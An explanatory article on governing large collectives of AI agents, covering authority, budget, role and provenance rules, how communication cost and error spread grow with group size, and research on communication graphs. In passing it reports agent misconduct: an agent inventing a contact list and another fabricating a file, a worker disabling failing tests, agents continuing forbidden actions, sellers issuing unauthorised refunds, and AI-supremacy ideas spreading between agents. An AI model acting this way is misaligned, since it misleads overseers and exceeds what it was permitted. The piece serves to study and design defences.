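# Governing large populations of cooperating AI agents through authority, budget, role and provenance rules

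## Agent collectives and the rules that restrict their interaction

Governing a collective of AI agents means deciding which agents may message, instruct, pay or rely on which others, and enforcing those decisions while the agents work. The subject draws on both computer security, which has long dealt with which programs may access which files, and the study of organisations. It became a practical concern when companies began to run language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) in groups that pass work to one another.

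### Agents, principals and interactions

In this field, an agent is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the model plans how to advance its task, acts through the tools it has, and observes the outcome before planning again. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent. Two agents with the same model and instructions still count as two because each has its own context, which is the text the model can see while it works.

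A collective is a set of agents working on shared or linked tasks. Every agent has a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and some have several. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, names itself, the operators who build on its models and the end users as Claude's principals. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, uses the term more broadly to include every link in a chain of command, from the human to each agent that receives authority from the link before. The narrower sense is more useful when someone must be held accountable for a failure, since nobody can effectively sue or dismiss an agent.

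Interaction is any act by which one agent affects another, whether a message, an instruction, a payment or a change to something both use. A rule that covered only messages would have missed the misleading file in a case Reid and colleagues describe. The case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second agent, a Claude model, created an empty file with a plausible name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four searched for four days, while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

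### How agents divide a task

Usually one agent, the orchestrator, directs others, its subagents. The orchestrator takes the task from the principal, splits it up and starts a subagent for each part with a written instruction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, each subagent has its own context, instructions, set of tools and permissions. It works independently and returns only a summary. Its usage counts towards the same limit as the main conversation.

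Subagents can save time. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), an exploratory essay built from one incident, argues that their value lies in keeping text out of the orchestrator's context, where every extra piece competes for the model's attention. But an orchestrator that has read only a subagent's summary does not know how the subagent arrived at it, and must either rely on it or have the work done again. Delegation means handing over a task together with some of the power needed to do it, and most of the rules in this field exist because delegation can go wrong.

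Most companies are still some way from large collectives. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted up to mid-2026 had plenty of agents but seldom connected them by design. Coding tools, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel, were the main exception. A programming collective is therefore a natural case to reason with. Imagine a software company that maintains one large product with 100 agents, all of them its own:

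| Agents | Number | Takes instructions from | May instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | The company | The nine team leads |
| Team leads | 9 | The coordinator | The ten workers in their own team |
| Workers | 90 | Their own team lead | Nobody |

There are 99 lines of command, nine from the coordinator to the leads and ninety from the leads to the workers. Far more pairs of agents could in principle talk to each other.

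### Telling and ordering

Two graphs describe such a collective. In the communication graph, an arrow from one agent to another means that the first may send the second a message. In the authority graph, an arrow means that the first may instruct the second or delegate powers to it. The software company's authority graph consists of the 99 lines of command. Its communication graph could have the same arrows, or it could have more, so that leads can consult each other and a worker can warn a different team about a fault.

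An agent can instruct another only if a communication path connects them, so the authority graph depends on the communication graph. But permission to communicate does not by itself confer authority. For example, a worker allowed to tell another team's lead about a fault does not thereby gain the right to order a repair.

People in offices can tell a remark from an order without much thought, but language models easily lose the distinction because both reach them as similar-looking text in their context. Reid and colleagues note that models generally are not trained to question the authority behind a prompt, and that receiving agents tend to assume someone further up approved the request. Security engineers call the resulting failure a confused deputy, in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent carries out the request.

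A drastic remedy is to remove all direct channels between agents. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines an agent as a function that reads its role's part of the shared state, along with outside inputs such as a model's reply or a human decision. The definition includes no input for messages from other agents, so the agents can only form a hub-and-spoke network. This prevents false orders between agents, but it also prevents direct warnings, which the software company would probably want to keep.

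### Four rules and a single message

Four kinds of rules restrict how agents may interact. Authority rules determine whose instructions an agent may act on and how much of its authority it may delegate. Budget rules cap the total resources that an agent and those it delegates to may use, and the total effects they may cause. Role rules determine which actions an agent may take, which data it may use and which partners it may interact with, based on its job. Provenance rules determine how much a piece of content may influence agents' actions, based on where it came from. A governance layer, which is software outside the agents, applies these rules to each proposed interaction before it takes effect and keeps a record.

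Suppose a worker in the company's billing team writes to the lead of the platform team: "The new date library breaks invoicing. Roll it back in production." The communication graph allows this message because workers can write to the leads of other teams.

The authority rule treats the message's two sentences differently. The first is information. The second is an order, but the authority graph has no arrow from the billing worker to the platform lead, so the lead receives it as a request and may decline.

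The budget rule applies twice. Sending the message uses one unit of the worker's daily allowance for messages to other teams, and if the allowance were used up, the message would have to wait. If the lead agrees to act, the computing time for the tests comes out of the platform team's budget.

Under the role rule, the billing worker could not have carried out the rollback itself, because its job covers only billing code. The platform lead can change library versions in the test system, but changes to production need a human at the company.

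Under the remaining rule, provenance, the governance layer attaches to the message its actual sender and a record of what the claim derives from. In this case the worker never ran the invoices but read about the fault in a stranger's post on a public forum. Each message carries an integrity label that marks how far its content may direct actions. The least trusted source sets the label, so this message's label is low. A claim with a low label can prompt an inquiry but cannot justify a rollback, so the lead instructs one of its own workers to run the invoice tests.

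Any of these rules can stop a message that satisfies the others. Without the provenance rule, the forum post would have reached the platform lead under a colleague's name. A lead acting within its authority and role could still use a month's worth of computing in an afternoon if it had no budget limit.

Recent designs combine the rules in similar ways. In *L3M* (2026), open-source software for running agents, authority and budget can only narrow as they pass down a tree of agents, a property called attenuation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists six conditions that an agent system should always meet, including attenuation, provenance on messages and a budget on every loop. *Bounded Agents* combines the authority and role rules in one calculation. At each handover, the receiving agent gets only the authority that the delegating agent held and that the receiving agent's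 own role allows. Infrastructure outside the agents performs this calculation.

### The organisational tradition

Authority, budget, role and provenance rules are all older than language models. Around the turn of the century, researchers studied multi-agent systems made of conventional programs, and many treated coordination as a problem of organisational design. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) defines the organisation of such a system as the "roles, relationships, and authority structures which govern its behavior". It describes nine forms, including hierarchies, markets, and coalitions that agents form for one purpose and then dissolve.

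The 100-agent software company is a hierarchy in Horling and Lesser's terms. Data typically travel up a hierarchy and control flows down, so workers report to their leads and take orders from them. Each agent deals with only a small part of the population and is less distracted by irrelevant data. As in human firms, the structure may lose its cohesion if the agent at the top fails, and that agent becomes a bottleneck if it receives everything that those below it produce. Horling and Lesser report general agreement that no single form of organization suits every situation.

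*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) addresses how to make agents follow an organization's rules in open systems, where participants come from different developers and may cheat. It describes software that runs "electronic institutions", which consist of roles, scenes (meetings with a fixed protocol for who may say what, and when) and norms that create obligations, such as paying after an accepted offer. Agents never interact directly. Each has a program called a governor, which forwards its messages to the scene's manager, and the manager checks them against the protocol and the current state of the scene. In a demonstration auction, one buyer bid for zero units at 18 euros. The scene manager rejected the bid, and the governor notified the buyer that it had failed.

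The closest precedent for the four rules is even earlier. *Law-Governed Interaction* (Minsky and Ungureanu, 2000) places a trusted program, the controller, between each agent and the network. All controllers in a group carry the same explicit "law". Each controller also keeps a record that its agent cannot alter, typically of the agent's role, privileges and tokens such as a budget.

Minsky and Ungureanu's worked example protects a database from overload. Each query uses one unit of budget, and controllers do not forward a query from an agent that has none. An agent in the role of regulator issues the units and may give them to a few managers, who distribute them among their staff. When a manager passes on units, its controller checks that the manager has enough and deducts them before sending them, so transfers never increase the total budget. The scheme also provides a basic form of provenance.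 Controllers attach a fingerprint of the law to each message and accept only messages whose fingerprint matches their own. If the controllers work correctly, agents cannot insert forged messages from outside. Messages can still misstate their sender if the law provides for it, which Minsky and Ungureanu consider useful in some cases. Their paper deals mainly with accidental violations, and guarding against deliberate ones also requires certified controllers and digital signatures.

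### What language models changed

The older systems could refuse a bad message mechanically because they dictated the form of every message. A bid for zero units is easy to catch when the number of units has its own field. Shi, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, link their work to the organisational tradition but note that agents now express proposals in natural language, may deal with outside parties, and may not be able to see the constraints that apply to them. If a sales agent writes "we can probably do something on the price if you order today", a program first has to work out whether this is an offer.

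Agents also misread each other. Reid and colleagues describe an office assistant that passes on a contractor's request for a trip to Sydney without naming the departure airport or the cabin class. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Both agents stayed within their permissions. A form with required fields would have stopped the booking, and Reid and colleagues rate replacing free text with such forms among their top controls. They cite one study in which about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents.

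An agent may also fail to follow a rule it has been given. In the older systems, a role was an entry in a record that other software checked. *AgentCity* (2026) says that popular frameworks for building groups of language-model agents, such as AutoGen and CrewAI, assign roles by prompt and assume that all the agents have a single owner. A role assigned by prompt is text that the model may or may not act on. Confidentiality rules in prompts can fail in the same way. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which agents that summarised meetings between several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions in their prompts.

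The main reason for checking proposals outside the model is that the model may propose forbidden actions. Shi and colleagues had language-model sellers bargain with difficult buyers, drawn from 50 profiles that a language model had helped to write. Some buyers pleaded or threatened, and others tried to talk the seller into unauthorised refunds. With no outside check, the sellers carried out at least one forbidden action in 88% of the negotiations. A control layer between proposal and execution cut this to zero and raised the share of deals within the rules from 12% to 96%, partly because it repaired bad offers as well as blocking them. If the seller's minimum was $90 and the model proposed $85, for example, the layer changed the offer to $90. The zero is largely due to the design of the test, since the layer enforced the same kind of limits that the researchers scored. It is also much easier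 for software to compare an offer with a minimum price than to check whether a meeting summary reveals confidential information.

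## Why letting every agent interact with every other scales badly

The simplest communication graph lets every agent message every other. Nobody has to design it, and an agent that needs help can always reach whichever agent has the answer. It is often a sensible choice for three or four agents. But as a collective grows, the number of possible conversations increases much faster than the number of agents, and so does the number of routes by which a mistake can spread.

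Frederick Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because of the extra communication. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies the argument to agents and proposes that they take specialised roles and pass their work through a coordinator.

### Counting channels and tokens

Each of n agents can pair with n − 1 others, and each pair includes two agents, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair can send messages in both directions, there are n(n − 1) directed channels. The 100-agent software company would have 4,950 pairs and 9,900 channels. With 200 agents, it would have 19,900 pairs, about four times as many.

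Suppose instead that each team's ten workers and lead can all talk to one another, but only the leads can talk to the coordinator. Eleven agents form 55 pairs, so the nine teams have 495 in total. The leads' links to the coordinator add nine more, making 504. In a strict tree, where workers talk only to their own lead, there are 99 pairs, each linking a worker to its lead or a lead to the coordinator.

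Channels cost money because agents have to read what arrives on them. Providers measure a model's reading and writing in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If every agent sends one 200-token message along each of its channels in every round of work, the three structures compare as follows:

| Structure | Pairs | Directed channels | Tokens all agents read per round | Tokens one worker reads per round |
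|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 4,950 | 9,900 | 1,980,000 | 19,800 |
| Free talk within teams | 504 | 1,008 | 201,600 | 2,000 |
| Strict tree | 99 | 198 | 39,600 | 200 |

Broadcasting reduces the number of tokens agents write, but not the number they read. If each agent writes a single message to all the others, the company pays for only 20,000 written tokens per round, but 99 agents still read each message. *s$^3$* (2026), a study of training agents to work in teams, makes the same count and adds that each agent's token allowance stays fixed while the incoming messages increase with team size. Beyond some size, reading those messages would use up an agent's whole allowance.

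The table also understates the tokens a long job uses, because it counts each message only once. Messages stay in an agent's context, which the model processes again on every turn. After ten rounds of all-to-all contact, each agent has 198,000 tokens of other agents' messages in its context. If each agent processes its accumulated messages once per round, the company's total for the ten rounds is about 109 million tokens, not 19.8 million. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded this kind of rereading in teams of programming agents. Most of the tokens the agents processed were old context, about 10.5 million per run in teams of eight.

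Limiting how many agents each agent hears from slows the growth in messages. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (Gou and Liu, 2026) compares the number of messages sent over R rounds. If all n agents message each other, the total is Rn(n − 1). If each agent hears from at most k others per round, the total is at most Rnk, which grows in proportion to n. With 100 agents and a cap of ten, that is at most 1,000 messages per round, almost the same as free talk within teams. Messages within teams also grow in proportion to the number of agents, as long as the company expands by adding teams rather than enlarging them.

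The billing worker who warned the platform team's lead about a faulty library needed a channel that none of the restricted structures in the table includes. Giving every worker a one-way channel to the leads of the eight other teams would add 720 channels to the team structure, or 144,000 tokens per round if the workers used them all. The structure's total would still be less than a fifth of the all-to-all figure.

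### What teams send in practice

Agents do not message everyone in every round. Destefanis and Aste ran 1,902 programming jobs with teams of up to 16 Claude agents and logged every message. In one task, each agent wrote one or more steps of a processing chain. For teams of two to eight agents, the number of messages grew roughly as n^1.92, where n is the team size, which is close to quadratic. Much of the growth came from agents making first contact early in the run. In a second task, where agents had to piece together a specification from parts, each directed channel carried about three messages in a team of two but 1.27 in a team of eight.

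On a longer chain with 16 steps, teams of four, eight and 16 agents sent averages of 21.4, 47.0 and 46.8 messages, so the number stopped growing beyond eight agents. Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents to the largest teams doesn't increase the number of messages, because the agents switch from writing to individuals to addressing the whole team.

That conclusion holds for messages sent, but the number received grows faster. An average run with eight agents had 34.6 messages to individuals and 12.3 broadcasts, each going to seven others, for a total of about 121 deliveries. With 16 agents, there were 12.2 individual messages and 34.0 broadcasts to 15 others, or about 522 deliveries. If agents read everything they receive, doubling the team more than quadrupled the reading, as the quadratic formula predicts.

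The number of channels the agents used depended on the task. In teams of eight piecing together a specification, the average agent kept in contact with 5.5 of the other seven. On the shorter chain it kept in contact with three, since it mainly had to agree on its inputs and outputs with its neighbours. The specification had only four parts, so four of the eight agents had nothing to contribute, yet they sent 62% of the messages. According to Destefanis and Aste, this is because an agent with no part of the specification has to ask the others for everything.

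### How a mistake spreads

Any channel that carries useful information can also carry a bad idea. Suppose a worker at the software company starts switching off failing tests instead of repairing the code, and recommends this to its colleagues. If it contacts k of them before something corrects it, and each takes up the practice with probability p, the worker produces kp new adopters on average, each of which spreads it in the same way. The number of adopters tends to multiply if kp is above 1, and the chain tends to die out if kp is below 1.

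With a p of 0.02, a worker that contacts all 99 other agents produces 1.98 new adopters on average. A worker that can reach only the ten others in its team produces 0.2. In the team, the expected number of agents that ever adopt the practice, including the first, is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. With all-to-all contact, the fifth generation alone would average about 30 adopters, though by then the formula overstates the spread because many contacts reach agents that have already adopted. The first adopter has a 14% chance of converting nobody in the fully connected company, compared with 82% in the team.

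Epidemiologists use the same product to predict whether a disease will spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, treating k as the rate at which an agent passes on unsafe behaviour multiplied by the time until correction or containment. Faster correction can therefore reduce k, as can having fewer channels. If correction came after half of the 99 contacts, k for the fully connected company would be 0.99, just below the threshold.

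The value of 0.02 is only an illustration, and the real probability depends heavily on what agents receive. Wu and colleagues gave agents unfinished work records in which a modified model was about to take a forbidden action, and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups, the agents carried out the forbidden action in 40–95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. Such a record influences an agent much more strongly than a colleague's suggestion, because the harmful work appears to be the agent's own. Wu and colleagues also report no outbreak that spread by itself. But if p were as high as 0.4, a worker in a team of 11 would produce four new adopters, and confining the practice to the team would not stop it from taking over that team. Teams of this size stay below the threshold only when p is under 0.1.

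A company can also lower p and leave the channels open. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve ideas that agents would adopt and pass on, ranging from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. In teams of six programming agents, some models took up the AI supremacy idea while others, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were immune. The ideas spread less when the first carrier could reach the team only through one other agent, but they had been evolved for fully connected teams, which probably exaggerated the difference. A short warning in the agents' instructions made the agents almost completely immune. A company that can warn its agents about a specific danger may therefore not need to cut many channels. Warnings help less against ordinary technical mistakes that nobody has foreseen.

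### Does each new channel add a contact?

The comparison between 1.98 and 0.2 assumes that agents use every extra channel. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) shows that new channels increase the early spread of an error if each channel carries a fixed amount of communication. If each sender instead has a fixed total to divide among its recipients, the average number of new adopters doesn't depend on the number of channels. A worker limited to ten messages before correction would therefore produce 0.2 adopters in either structure, although with all-to-all channels the new adopter could be in any team.

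Niu and colleagues tested the first case with six copies of Grok 4.3 and 36 invented questions. They planted a false answer in one agent and counted how many of its direct contacts accepted it. The average was 0.67 when each agent had two contacts, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with all five. A third of the contacts accepted the answer in each arrangement, so the increase came entirely from reaching more agents. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and for its colleague's, and always followed the higher score. The test therefore confirms that more contacts accept a false answer when an agent has more of them, but it does not measure how easily agents are misled in ordinary work.

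Niu and colleagues also give an argument for keeping more channels. Agents can catch mistakes by comparing answers, and with too few channels they have too few answers to compare. If each agent is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, an agent needs answers from 16 others for a majority vote to reach 90% accuracy, so a team of 11 would be too small. However, agents that run on the same model often make the same errors, which makes real votes less accurate than this calculation suggests.

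### Without correction, restriction only buys time

The model assumes that something eventually corrects each adopter. Without correction, an adopter keeps making contacts for as long as the collective runs. Even an unlikely conversion then happens sooner or later, and the practice spreads to every agent that has a path to it, which in a connected communication graph is every agent.

The structure still determines how long this takes. Suppose each channel from an adopter to a non-adopter has a 2% chance per round of converting the receiver. In the fully connected company, most of the 100 agents would typically adopt within about ten rounds. In the team structure, the practice can leave the first team only through the channel from its lead to the coordinator, and that step takes 50 rounds on average. Each of the coordinator's eight channels to the other leads then takes another 50 rounds on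 average. The delay helps only if the company uses it to find the problem and correct the agents involved.

Correction may also be harder than the model suggests. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) studied simulated groups of 30 agents that had to decide whether to believe a claim about the next day's temperature. The researchers gradually added agents that never gave up the belief, until the whole group shared it. When they then removed this pressure, the other agents still believed the claim.

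Their measurements also cast doubt on the kp model's assumption that each contact acts independently. An agent's chance of accepting a claim stayed low until enough peers endorsed it, then rose steeply. A plausible claim needed endorsement from three expert peers out of ten, or from more than nine unreliable ones. If agents respond to the share of their contacts who believe something, full connection can protect them from an isolated mistake. One adopter makes up a tenth of a teammate's contacts in a team of 11, but only about a hundredth in the fully connected company.

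For the same reason, tight-knit groups can help a claim spread. When Banerjee and Moghaddas kept the number of contacts per agent constant, a borderline claim reached 67% of agents in networks where an agent's contacts also knew each other, compared with 43% in random networks. They used small models and a very simple kind of claim, so the percentages probably do not carry over to programming teams. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a bad practice will die out in a tight-knit team just because few agents can hear about it.

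Restricted graphs also have weak points. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents, using response patterns from four language models. Pairs of agents repeatedly tried to agree on a word. The sparsest networks took up to 12 times as long as fully connected populations to settle on one. Once a population had settled, the researchers planted agents that always used the other word and measured how many it took to overturn the convention. For most models, it took fewer in a network than in a fully connected population. In the network with the most uneven connections, the median was 16% of the population when the planted agents were placed at random, and 3% when they held the best-connected positions. In the software company, the coordinator and the leads hold those positions.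 A tree slows the spread of a mistake that starts with a worker, but it makes the reliability of those ten agents much more important.

### Eighty agents build a game

Cost and exposure are reasons to restrict channels only if the group can still do its work. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports two experiments on how large groups of agents perform when they can all talk to each other.

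In the first experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic compared five Claude models and three prompts. One prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. Another specified which kinds of teams to form, such as core programming or play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

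The main measure was the share of pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's main code, that the agents merged into that code. The share fell as the groups grew, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them unmerged. The proposals often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. If any two agents can get in each other's way, we would expect this decline, because ten agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160.

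Newer models avoided the problem in different ways. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of work on shared files. Regardless of merge rate, every group's game was bad, with an incomprehensible interface and a pace that did not suit human players.

The prompts that assigned roles or a chief executive made little difference. When Destefanis and Aste named one agent as coordinator in its prompt, messages also did not concentrate on that agent, and the teams did not reliably succeed more often. Both results are evidence against relying on a title in a prompt. They are weak evidence about a hierarchy that software enforces, because the agents in both experiments could still message whomever they liked. Anthropic did not run a version with fewer channels, so its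 experiment cannot show whether restricting communication would have raised the older models' merge rates.

Agents that can talk freely may still fail to settle their disagreements. In another of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, eight agents each wrote one step of a calculation and had to agree whether to round the figures at every step or only at the end. All ten teams discussed rounding, but all ten failed because they never reached an agreement and no agent had the authority to decide.

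Agents may also make the same choice without influencing each other. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". Cutting channels between agents doesn't prevent such coincidences and may remove the agents' means of resolving them, as in another of Anthropic's tests, where agents with no other way to coordinate flooded a shared job queue. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that AI companies underestimate such correlated failures, because one feature of a shared environment could mislead every agent that encounters it.

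### Forty-five agents look for security flaws

Anthropic's second experiment was more favourable to free communication. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all of them shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents search assigned parts of the code without talking to each other.

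With Mythos Preview, the 45 communicating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Overall, the group found about ten flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, but the independent agents were restricted to the core code, and about half of the group's flaws were outside it.

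Which comparison is right depends on the question. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible for its money should count all 266. Counting only flaws in the core code is a fairer test of whether talking makes agents better at searching the same code. Anderson's summary that results per token were similar is true only for the core code. Even there, the design does not isolate the effect of the forum, because the group could choose where to search and the independent agents could not. Independent agents with the same freedom might also have done better.

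The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, and the independent agents found nine that the much larger search missed. The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to become more valuable. The model also mattered, since a group running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

This task suits large groups unusually well because if one agent overlooks a flaw, the others can carry on unaffected. In the game experiment, one agent's change to a shared file could make another agent's work unusable. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two outcomes, although Anthropic did not test it directly.

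Studies of smaller groups also show mixed results. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of agents on multiple-choice exams. In abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 60.78% with two agents to 72.55% with four, then fell to 64.71% with eight. The pattern persisted when the researchers held context length constant, so they attribute the decline to coordination rather than the amount of text. These percentages would fit a test with as few as 51 questions, in which case the decline amounts to four questions. Communication clearly helps on other tasks. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), teams of three to five agents solved more than three times as many puzzle games as isolated agents.

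The evidence therefore supports the claim that, if agents use all the channels open to them, the cost of reading messages and the number of routes by which a mistake can spread both grow with the square of the group's size, whatever the job. It does not support a general rule that fully connected groups do worse work. The effect on results depends on how closely the agents' tasks are linked and how well the model handles shared work. The case for restricting interaction is much stronger for the software company, whose agents all change the same product, than for a group searching separate pieces of code.

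## Choosing who may communicate with whom

A company that doesn't let every agent message every other must decide which channels to keep. Each channel it removes leaves agents with less to read and gives mistakes one less way to spread. But useful information then has to pass through more agents, and the company may come to depend on a few of them.

### Six communication graphs

The table below compares six ways to connect 100 agents. A link joins two agents that can talk directly. The longest path is the number of links on the shortest route between the two agents that are furthest apart.

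| Graph | Arrangement of the 100 agents | Links | Longest path | Point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | One hub talks to 99 others | 99 | 2 | The hub, without which nobody can talk |
| Tree | The coordinator talks to nine leads, and each lead to ten workers | 99 | 4 | The coordinator, who connects the teams, or a lead, who connects ten workers to everyone else |
| Layers | Ten layers of ten, where each agent talks to everyone in the neighbouring layers | 900 | 9 | No single agent, only a whole layer |
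| Linked teams | Everyone talks freely within nine teams of 11, and the leads and coordinator all talk to one another | 540 | 3 | A lead, who connects its team to the rest |
| Small-world | Agents in a ring talk to their four nearest neighbours, with 20 random shortcuts across the ring | 220 | Roughly 10, or 25 without the shortcuts | None |
| Complete | Everyone talks to everyone | 4,950 | 1 | None |

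Connecting 100 agents takes at least 99 links, so the star and the tree use the fewest links possible. The tree has longer paths than the star, but it spreads the hub's work over ten agents. Layers suit work that moves through stages, such as design, programming and review, but if messages can only move forward, a reviewer cannot ask a designer what a requirement meant.

### What relayed messages lose

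Suppose a billing worker wants to warn a worker on the platform team about a faulty library. In the tree, the warning takes four hops, passing through the billing lead, the coordinator and the platform lead. If each hop preserves 95% of the relevant detail, about 81% arrives (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81). The platform worker might learn that the library is faulty but not which version.

With linked teams, the same warning takes three hops, and 86% of its detail survives if each hop preserves an illustrative 95%. If workers can write directly to the leads of other teams, it takes two hops and 90% survives. For the tree to deliver 95% of the detail, each hop would have to preserve 98.7%. These figures assume that losses are independent, which would not be true if every agent tended to drop the same kind of detail.

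Relays could forward the original text instead of summarising it, which would prevent most of the loss. But the coordinator, unlike the workers, would then have to read everything that passes between teams. If each of the 90 workers sends one 200-token message per round to a worker in another team, the coordinator reads 18,000 tokens per round, almost as much as each agent reads when everyone messages everyone.

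### Picking links under a message limit

The choice of links can be written as an optimisation problem. In the version that Gou and Liu use, n agents discuss a question for R rounds, and E_t is the set of directed channels they use in round t. The group's final answer is ŷ, the correct answer is y*, and Q(ŷ, y*) measures the quality of the final answer. The task is to choose the channels so as to

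maximise the expected value of Q(ŷ, y*), subject to |E_1| + |E_2| + … + |E_R| ≤ B,

where |E_t| is the number of messages in round t and B is the ceiling on the total. A second constraint can limit each agent to hearing from at most k senders per round.

There are too many possible communication graphs to test them all. Among n agents, each of the n(n − 1) directed channels can be open or closed, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)) graphs. That is more than a billion for six agents and a number with 2,981 digits for 100. Testing one graph means running the whole group on the task, so practical methods instead estimate which channels are likely to be useful.

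Gou and Liu's method, DySCo, makes a new estimate in every round:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.
2. For each receiver, the software gives every possible sender a score. With the default weights, this is 0.30 × trust in the sender + 0.20 × the sender's confidence + 0.25 × disagreement between the two agents + 0.15 × relevance of the sender's role − 0.10 × the cost of reading the message.
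3. Each receiver hears from the k senders with the highest scores.
4. Each of these senders writes at most 120 words, giving its main reason and one possible error in the receiver's answer.
5. The receiver keeps or revises its answer, giving more weight to senders with higher trust.
6. The software updates each agent's trust, using its previous trust, a verifier's rating of its reasoning and its agreement with the majority.
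7. The discussion stops when the answers have largely converged or after R rounds. A vote weighted by trust and confidence decides the final answer.

Suppose a receiver can hear from only one of two agents, whose messages have the same relevance (0.5) and cost (0.4). The first agent agrees with the receiver and scores 0.455, with a trust of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9. The second has lower trust (0.6) and confidence (0.7), but scores 0.605 because it disagrees with the receiver. The receiver therefore hears from the second agent, which is more likely to tell it something new.

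Gou and Liu tested DySCo on 300 questions from each of three sets, covering mathematics, logic and common sense. They used six agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, with k set to 2. DySCo used about 70% fewer tokens than full debate and was slightly more accurate on all three sets. On the mathematics questions, it scored 84.3% with 4,500 tokens per question, compared with 82.0% and 14,800 tokens for full debate. Choosing two senders per agent at random used about as many tokens as DySCo but scored 80.5%, so the way DySCo chooses links seems to matter.

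Fewer links account for only part of DySCo's token saving. When Gou and Liu let agents write full-length messages, DySCo used 82% more tokens, or about 8,200 per mathematics question, which is still 45% below full debate. The rest of the saving came from shorter messages, which a fully connected group could also use.

It is also unclear whether the method would work for 100 agents. The largest test had 12, and Gou and Liu raised k with group size, to about a third of the number of agents. At that ratio, 100 agents would send about 3,300 messages per round, a third of the number for full connection, and the total would still grow with the square of the group's size. Keeping k at 2 would cut this to 200 messages, but these tests don't show whether accuracy would hold up.

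### Learning the whole graph in advance

Other methods train a separate model to design the graph before the agents start. For *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran groups of agents with standard graphs on many tasks and recorded their accuracy and cost. They used the results to train a predictor, which estimates how well a graph will perform, and a generator, which proposes graphs. For a new task, the generator starts from random noise and refines it into a graph over many steps, each guided by the predictor's estimates.

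Across six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the graphs from this method averaged 85.74% accuracy. The same model without collaboration scored 81.75% and the best rival method scored 84.49%, so earlier methods already achieved most of the improvement over a single agent.

Designers of larger collectives might choose links between teams instead of individuals. In *GoAgent* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes candidate teams with fixed internal links, such as a debugging team made up of a code reviewer, a syntax checker and a logic validator. A model trained on the smallest graphs that produced correct answers then adds teams one at a time and predicts which earlier teams should send their results to the new one. Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93.84% on six benchmarks and about 17% fewer tokens.

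Both methods need many past tasks with answers that software can check. The software company has tests for its code, but no correct answer for most of its design decisions. The methods also optimise accuracy and cost, and neither accounts for whether one agent should have access to another's information. A company could still use them if it first decided which channels to permit and let the method choose only among those.

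### When sparse graphs fail to reach agreement

The evidence so far favours sparse graphs, but it comes from small groups answering questions. Results from larger groups favour denser graphs. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested groups of 4 to 100 agents on AgentsNet, a benchmark in which agents can message only their neighbours in a given graph. The graphs included small-world networks, hierarchies and scale-free networks, in which a few agents have far more links than the rest.

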